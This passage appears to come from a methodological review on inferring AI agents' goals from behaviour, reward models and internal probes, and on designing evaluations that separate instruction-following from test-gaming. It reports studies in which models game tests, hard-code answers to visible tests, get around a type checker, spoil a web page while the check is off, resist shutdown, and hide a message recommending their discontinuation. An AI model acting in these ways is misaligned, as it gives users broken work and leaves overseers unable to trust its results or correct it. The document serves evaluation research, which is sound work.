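They tested this with five reward models whose scores they knew. The true and reconstructed scores ranked answers similarly, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 or more in every case, which doesn't match its results. When two answers were compared, the same one scored higher under both the true and reconstructed rewards 84% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

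They also trained the original model again, this time on the reconstructed rewards. In one comparison, the original model earned 2.15 points of true reward, the model trained on the true reward earned 4.55, and the model trained on the reconstruction earned 4.41, so the reconstruction produced 94% of the gain. But the model trained on the reconstruction earned its reward partly with different answers. By a measure of how much the models' answers differ overall, it closed only about half the gap between the original model and the one trained on the true reward.

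A simpler method that trained directly on the two models' answers, without reconstructing a separate reward, did slightly better, at 4.52 points. A reconstructed reward, like a preference model of a player, should have an advantage when the situation changes, but Beigi and colleagues don't test that. They can, however, break their reconstructed reward down into features, such as padding or needless caveats, and see which ones raise the score. Finding the features behind a particular fault takes at least a hundred or so examples of it.

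Chen and colleagues' program, Obj-Disco, is meant to describe objectives in plain language. It uses versions of a model saved during training, along with the reward for each answer. A language model examines how the answers change and suggests objectives, such as "increase response length". The program keeps the suggestion that best explains the part of the reward that earlier objectives don't explain, and checks that other language models can apply the description consistently. It repeats this process to produce a short list of weighted objectives. Obj-Disco has an easier problem than an evaluator who has only the model's behavior, because it also has the rewards.

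Chen and colleagues measure accuracy by training a new model on the discovered objectives and dividing its true reward by that of a model trained on the true reward itself. This ratio was consistently above 90%, both for rewards they had built from three known objectives and for publicly available reward models. But the ratio also depends on how well the model scored before training. If an untrained model already scores 8 points and full training brings it to 10, a model that scores 9 gets 90% but has made only half the gain. Subtracting the starting score from both rewards, as Everitt and colleagues do with the score of random behavior, would make the ratio easier to interpret.

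People also noticed the similarity, though not reliably. Participants saw an answer from the original trained model alongside four candidates, and they chose the answer from Obj-Disco's model as most similar 36% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model's answer.

The program can also reveal objectives that nobody intended. Chen and colleagues applied it to a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. It found an undesirable objective, such as being more willing to discuss illegal acts, in 59% of 34 trials. Asking a language model for a list of objectives in a single request found no undesirable ones. A list of 15 objectives that people had prepared in advance did almost as well as the program, at 44%. Another language model decided which objectives counted as undesirable, so the 59% measures how often objectives were flagged, not how often the flags were correct.

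As with Beigi and colleagues' method, the main tests show that a new model trained on the inferred objectives ends up much like the original, but they don't show whether those objectives predict what either model would do in an unfamiliar kind of task.

### When beliefs don't reach the action

Okcu and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to single moves. They recorded 3,194 moves from 200 runs of GPT-OSS-20B in a 9-by-9 maze with a key and a locked door. Their program gives each situation a value based on the model's internal activity in it, and assumes that the model tends to move to the neighboring situation with the highest value. They fitted the values on some situations and predicted the moves in others.

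The predictions were right 45.2% of the time for moves the model made after reasoning, and 29.2% for moves the researchers forced it to make without reasoning. Random guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. A more informative baseline would be to always guess the model's most frequent direction, especially for moves made without reasoning, where the model strongly favored some directions. That baseline might well have beaten 29.2%. The test situations also came from the same maze, so even the 45.2% doesn't show how accurate the predictions would be in a new layout.

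The method can be much more accurate when the moves follow a consistent goal. In a separate maze with four rooms, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0% when Okcu and colleagues replaced the agent's moves with those of a program that always takes a shortest route. The agent's own moves may be harder to predict because it makes mistakes, or because it chooses at random between equally short routes.

Assuming that the agent wanted to reach the goal, as its instructions said, might have worked better than using the fitted values. At points throughout its reasoning, the agent's favored move lay on a shortest route 76.7% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because two moves can both lie on a shortest route, but they suggest that an inferred reward should have to beat the stated goal as well as chance.

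The researchers also asked whether the agent acts on what it believes. They defined the belief-action gap as the expected value of the best move minus the expected value of the move the agent makes, both calculated from the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent believes there is a 70% chance it is in a place where moving right is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0, and a 30% chance it is in a place where those values are reversed. Moving right is then worth 0.7 on average and moving up 0.3. If the agent moves up, the gap is 0.4.

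With beliefs read out by probes, the average gap fell from 0.47 without reasoning to 0.27 after it. But the probes read the agent's position less accurately after reasoning (13% exactly right, compared with 35% without it). So reasoning seems to bring actions into line with beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate. The gap may also have shrunk partly because the researchers fitted the values separately for each condition, and values that fit the agent's moves better will make those moves look more sensible.

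In three cases, the agent walked into a wall but correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. It seems more likely that the agent had this information available and didn't use it than that it wanted to hit the wall, though an evaluator who knew only its answers might conclude that it wanted to.

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the agent's moves. When they gave the agent reasoning copied from a different situation, it put a probability of 60% to 67% on the move that reasoning had led to, and only 13% to 17% on its original move. Changing its internal activity had much less effect. Pushing that activity towards a particular move produced the move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. Even replacing all the internal activity they targeted with activity from another run worked in only 21% of cases. Yet a probe had been able to detect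 how decided the agent was from the same activity. So if a probe detects something that looks like a goal inside an agent, an evaluator still has to show that changing it changes what the agent does.

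## Planning a test of one agent's goals, with a worked example

### Agents and players as subjects

Unlike a game studio, an evaluator can rerun a subject from the middle of a task, but needs a complete copy of the situation at that point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 situations in a test environment whose tools fail at random. They restored each one and compared what followed with the original run, using a fixed script in place of a language model so that any difference had to come from the environment. Of the 24 restored runs, 9 differed from the original when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20% of the time.

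The saved files were identical, but they left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Saving that position too removed every difference. Copies restored from the same file had always matched each other, so the evaluator has to compare them with the original run to detect this fault.

Researchers can also run a test far more times with agents than with people. For *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected over 600,000 runs from 23 models. They randomly varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces and counted how often a model did something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model.

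Stating a goal in the prompt had one of the largest effects. It raised the rate of such behavior by a factor of roughly 1.5, according to *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's summary of this study. Unlike Mara, who brings her motives to the game, an agent may get its goal from the first line of its instructions. An evaluator who writes that line may later infer the same goal from the agent's behavior and mistake it for a discovery.

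The wording of a prompt can also greatly change an agent's behavior. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks in which a test contradicts the written description, so an agent can pass only by violating the description. A stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate of passing this way from 92% to 1%. The stricter prompt told the model to stop and report any faulty test, so it changed the instructions as well as the style.

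Other requests make little difference. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR's results for a task on which a model cheated 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and when the prompt asked for methods the designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. The position of an instruction can also matter. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

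The evaluator can also examine the internals of some agents. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted hidden objectives, including promoting an imaginary dessert, in two models. They found internal features tied to each objective, and suppressing these features reduced the planted behavior from 100% to 0%.

Behavior that nobody planted is harder to trace than a planted objective. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help predict how an edit to the prompt will change its behavior. The tools gave no clear advantage over reading the transcript. A planted objective often shows up inside the model as a concept that is absent from the prompt, while the cause of ordinary behavior is usually in the prompt. One tool's output included an explicit cause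 for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

Finally, a thousand runs of one model are repeated measurements of one subject. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares them to one participant reading many sentences. Treating the answers as if they came from different people will produce too many significant results. The runs may still be independent draws from that one model, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out, so they can support a claim about that model on the tested task. A claim about other tasks requires testing many tasks, and a claim about language models in general requires testing many models.

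### Three explanations and their predictions

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. An online shop uses a coding agent, and a user asks it to write a function that decides whether a customer may still return an order. The agent gets a written description of the rules and some automatic tests, which are the visible check. The evaluator considers three explanations of how it behaves:

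- A: it is doing what the user asked.
- B: it is trying to pass the visible check.
- C: it is saving effort.

Before any runs, the evaluator writes down how often each explanation predicts that the agent will deliver what the user asked for:

| Situation | A: request | B: check | C: effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests are correct and there is one obvious solution | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| One test is wrong; obeying it or the description is equally easy | 90% | 20% | 50% |
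| Tests cover few cases; a full solution takes much more work | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| One test is wrong; passing it takes a long workaround | 90% | 20% | 90% |

The percentages for A and B could come from copies of the agent with planted goals. For C, the evaluator assumes an agent that only wants to save effort picks at random when both options are equally easy.

The evaluator should discard the situation with correct tests and an obvious solution, because all three explanations predict the same behavior there. Real evaluations can also miss differences in this way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, and nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests. Differences between the agents appeared only in hidden tests, which combined features that the visible tests had checked one at a time.

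Zhao and colleagues call the gap between the two scores reward hacking, meaning that the agent gets the score without doing the job. But the gap was larger for weaker models and longer programs, which we would also expect if the agents were trying to build a working program and failing. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to establish reward hacking. Some programs are much clearer evidence. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests, which is hard to do by accident.

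The evaluator writes the predictions first partly to avoid being misled by chance. Suppose an agent cheats 10% of the time regardless of the scenario, and the evaluator runs 20 versions of a scenario ten times each. The version with the most cheating will have a rate of about 30% on average. If that version happens to mention a threat to the agent, and the evaluator removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 10%, which would make it look as if the threat had caused the cheating.

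Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. They had to adjust their own scenarios because the first versions produced almost no bad behavior. To limit the circularity, they tried each adjustment on randomly chosen models and feature combinations.

### A faulty test at equal effort

To separate A from B, the evaluator builds a situation where following the description is as easy as passing the test. In the description, the shop accepts returns up to and including day 30. One visible test is wrong and passes only if the function refuses a return on day 30. The agent can write "≤ 30" to follow the description or "< 30" to pass the test, so the two versions differ by one symbol.

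The effort must also be equal after the agent submits its work. If a failed test sends the agent back to work, passing the test saves effort, and B and C become hard to tell apart. The session therefore ends after one submission, whatever the result. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on one set of tasks from 33% to 38%.

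The prompt also has to say that the description takes precedence if it conflicts with a test. Otherwise, an agent that wants to do what the user asked might reasonably treat the test as the newer instruction. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a real case of unclear priorities. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down before it had finished a task, which looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

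An option to stop and ask for help would change what the test measures. When Zhong and colleagues added one, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. In the invented test, the agent has to submit one of the two versions, but it can add a short note about the conflict to either.

Scoring is easy here because the evaluator only has to run the function for day 30. Scoring larger programs takes judgment. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model that reads the solution. The language model was very good at recognizing clear cases of cheating, and hidden tests added little.

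### Fourteen out of twenty

The agent follows the description in 14 of 20 runs. By Bayes's rule, each of these 14 runs multiplies the odds of A over B by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. Each of the other six divides them by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. The result is

4.5¹⁴ ÷ 8⁶ ≈ 5,300

If the evaluator thought A and B equally likely beforehand and considered nothing else, A would now have a probability of 99.98%.

That would be a mistake, because A doesn't fit the data either. An agent that follows the description 90% of the time should do so in about 18 of 20 runs, and in 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time. The odds are high because B fits even worse, with a chance of about two in a million of producing 14 or more. Bayes's rule only compares the explanations on the list, so the evaluator also has to check whether the best one would often produce a result like this.

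The data favor C over A by about four to one, although the evaluator built this situation to separate A from B. An agent that picks at random will follow the description at least 14 times out of 20 about 6% of the time. The four-to-one ratio is weak support for C, because many other explanations would also predict a rate near the middle. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's true rate runs from 46% to 88%, which excludes the predictions of A and B but leaves a wide range of rates between them.

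### What to try next

The evaluator could start by reading the six runs in which the agent followed the test. Perhaps the agent never opened the description, or misread "up to and including". In that case A may be right about the goal, and the 90% prediction was too high because the agent was less careful than expected.

The agent's written reasoning can suggest explanations but is a poor way to confirm them. *why do models task game*, an investigation of cheating by coding agents, reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro would decide on an honest solution and then write something like "But wait, I want to pass". The researchers took five such sentences and had the model continue many times with and without them. The sentences raised the cheating rate by only 5 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval from −1 to 11. *Thought Branches* (2025) also argues that a single line of reasoning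 is not enough, and recommends regenerating it from different points to see what changes the outcome.

The 14 runs may also combine two different patterns of behavior. Suppose the description came last in the prompt in ten runs, and the tests came last in the other ten. The agent might have followed the description in all of the first ten but only four of the others. The overall rate of 70% would then be an average of 100% and 40%, and the agent would seem to give extra weight to whatever it read last.

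To test C, the evaluator should use a situation in which the user's option takes more work, and vary how much more. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a real test like this with Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to install a type checker, a program that looks for a common kind of coding error, and make its own work pass the check. The code already contained many such errors, and in 13% of runs the model found a way around the checker instead of fixing them all. The researchers predicted that if the model was trying to save effort, it would do this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. When asked what someone else should do in this situation, the model never recommended leaving the errors, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the task.

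The researchers also predicted that the model might try to hide a shortcut by choosing a narrow review of its work if it knew that its users would disapprove. This prediction failed, as the model never chose a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut. The researchers drew only a weak conclusion from this, because the model may have suspected a test or not understood how the choice of review could help it. A failed prediction is stronger evidence when the same test has already detected the behavior in a model known to have it.

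To test B, the evaluator can change one fact just before the agent decides. In *why do models task game*, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to speed up a web page without changing how it looked, while the automatic appearance check was off. In one run, it met the speed target by spoiling the page and submitted the work. The researchers returned to a point shortly before the model decided to do this and added a message saying the check was back on. The model then stopped cheating. A control message saying the check was still off had at most a minor effect, so the reminder alone didn't explain the change. However, the researchers had picked a rare case, as the model behaved this way in only 2 of 77 ordinary runs.

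In the shop example, one message could say that nobody will run the visible tests on the submitted function, and the control message could say that the tests will run as planned. B predicts that the agent will follow the description more often after the first message, while A and C predict no difference. The evaluator should choose the wording in advance, because almost any behavior will disappear under some wording if enough are tried. A message can also change more than intended. In a study Lin cites, a model told that one product has a higher price may assume that the whole market has changed.

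B may also be too coarse. In the same investigation, DeepSeek v4 Pro was given six tests, one of them wrong, so an honest solution passed only five. The model cheated more when the score was all or nothing than when five passes earned five-sixths of the points. An agent that wants a complete pass and one that is content with most of the points both care about the check, but they need separate predictions.

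The evaluator needs to test any new explanation on fresh runs. The explanation "It follows the description 70% of the time" fits the 20 runs perfectly because it only restates them. A better explanation also predicts what the agent will do when a full solution takes more work, or when the workaround is long.

### How many runs

Twenty runs were plenty for comparing 90% with 20%. Smaller differences take many more. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the agent picks at random (50%) or leans slightly towards the user's option (65%). With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real lean of this size, the number of independent runs is

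n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35))² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 85

Halving the difference you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of runs you need, so telling 57.5% from 50% takes about 350 runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives a similar example for whole benchmarks, where each agent needs about 9 runs to detect an improvement of two percentage points and 36 to detect an improvement of one.

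These numbers assume independent runs. If the evaluator wants to know about faulty tests in general, one function for a shop isn't enough, and runs in the same scenario will resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains it as the share of all the variation that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to the agent's inconsistency on the same task. With m runs in each scenario,

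effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For ρ = 0.3, this gives:

| Scenarios | Runs in each | Total runs | Worth, in independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 65 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 105 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Ten runs in each of 20 scenarios are therefore too few to tell 65% from 50%. Adding runs to the same 20 scenarios will never be enough, because together they can't be equivalent to more than 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67, independent runs. Spreading the original 200 runs over 50 scenarios is enough and takes no more computing, though someone has to write 30 more scenarios. It still helps to run each scenario a few times, because the evaluator can't estimate ρ from one run per scenario.

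Even a small correlation between runs on the same fact can increase the number of runs a test needs. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the memory an agent writes for itself, used ten runs on each of 36 facts and measured a correlation of 0.077, which raised the number of runs needed per group from 97 to 164.

### What the report of the test should state

Another evaluator should be able to repeat the test and to see which results would have counted against each explanation. For the shop example, the report could contain:

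| What to state | In the example |
|---|---|
| The agent | Exact model version, tools, settings, full prompts, dates |
| The predictions | The table for A, B and C, when it was written, and the source of each percentage |
| The scenarios | All of them, including discarded ones and the reasons |
| The scoring | What the function answers for day 30 |
| The number of runs | 20 in one scenario, and why 20 |
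| The result | 14 of 20, with an interval from 46% to 88% |
| The fit | 5,300 to 1 for A over B, but a 1% chance of so few under A |
| Signs of evaluation awareness | How often the agent mentioned a test, and how the evaluator looked |
| The conclusion | Neither A nor B fits; random choice at equal effort remains possible |

The version and the dates matter because, as Lin notes, companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, also covers whether the tested version differs from the released one and whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions without reporting it. If the evaluator tested five versions and published only the most reassuring result, the probabilities in the report would be wrong.

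When there are several scenarios, the report should give the result for each one, the average, and the intraclass correlation. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends justifying the number of repetitions, for example by a calculation like the one above. If the evaluator restarted runs from a saved point, Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also report how often an unchanged restart matched the original run. Single runs of a language model that chooses at random won't match exactly, so the evaluator has to compare rates over many restarts.

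If the evaluator publishes every scenario, developers may train later models on them, and those models may then recognize the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, has developers give an independent body the details that are too sensitive to publish. The public report then includes a statement from that body. The evaluator could do the same with some of the scenarios and keep them for testing the agent's next version.
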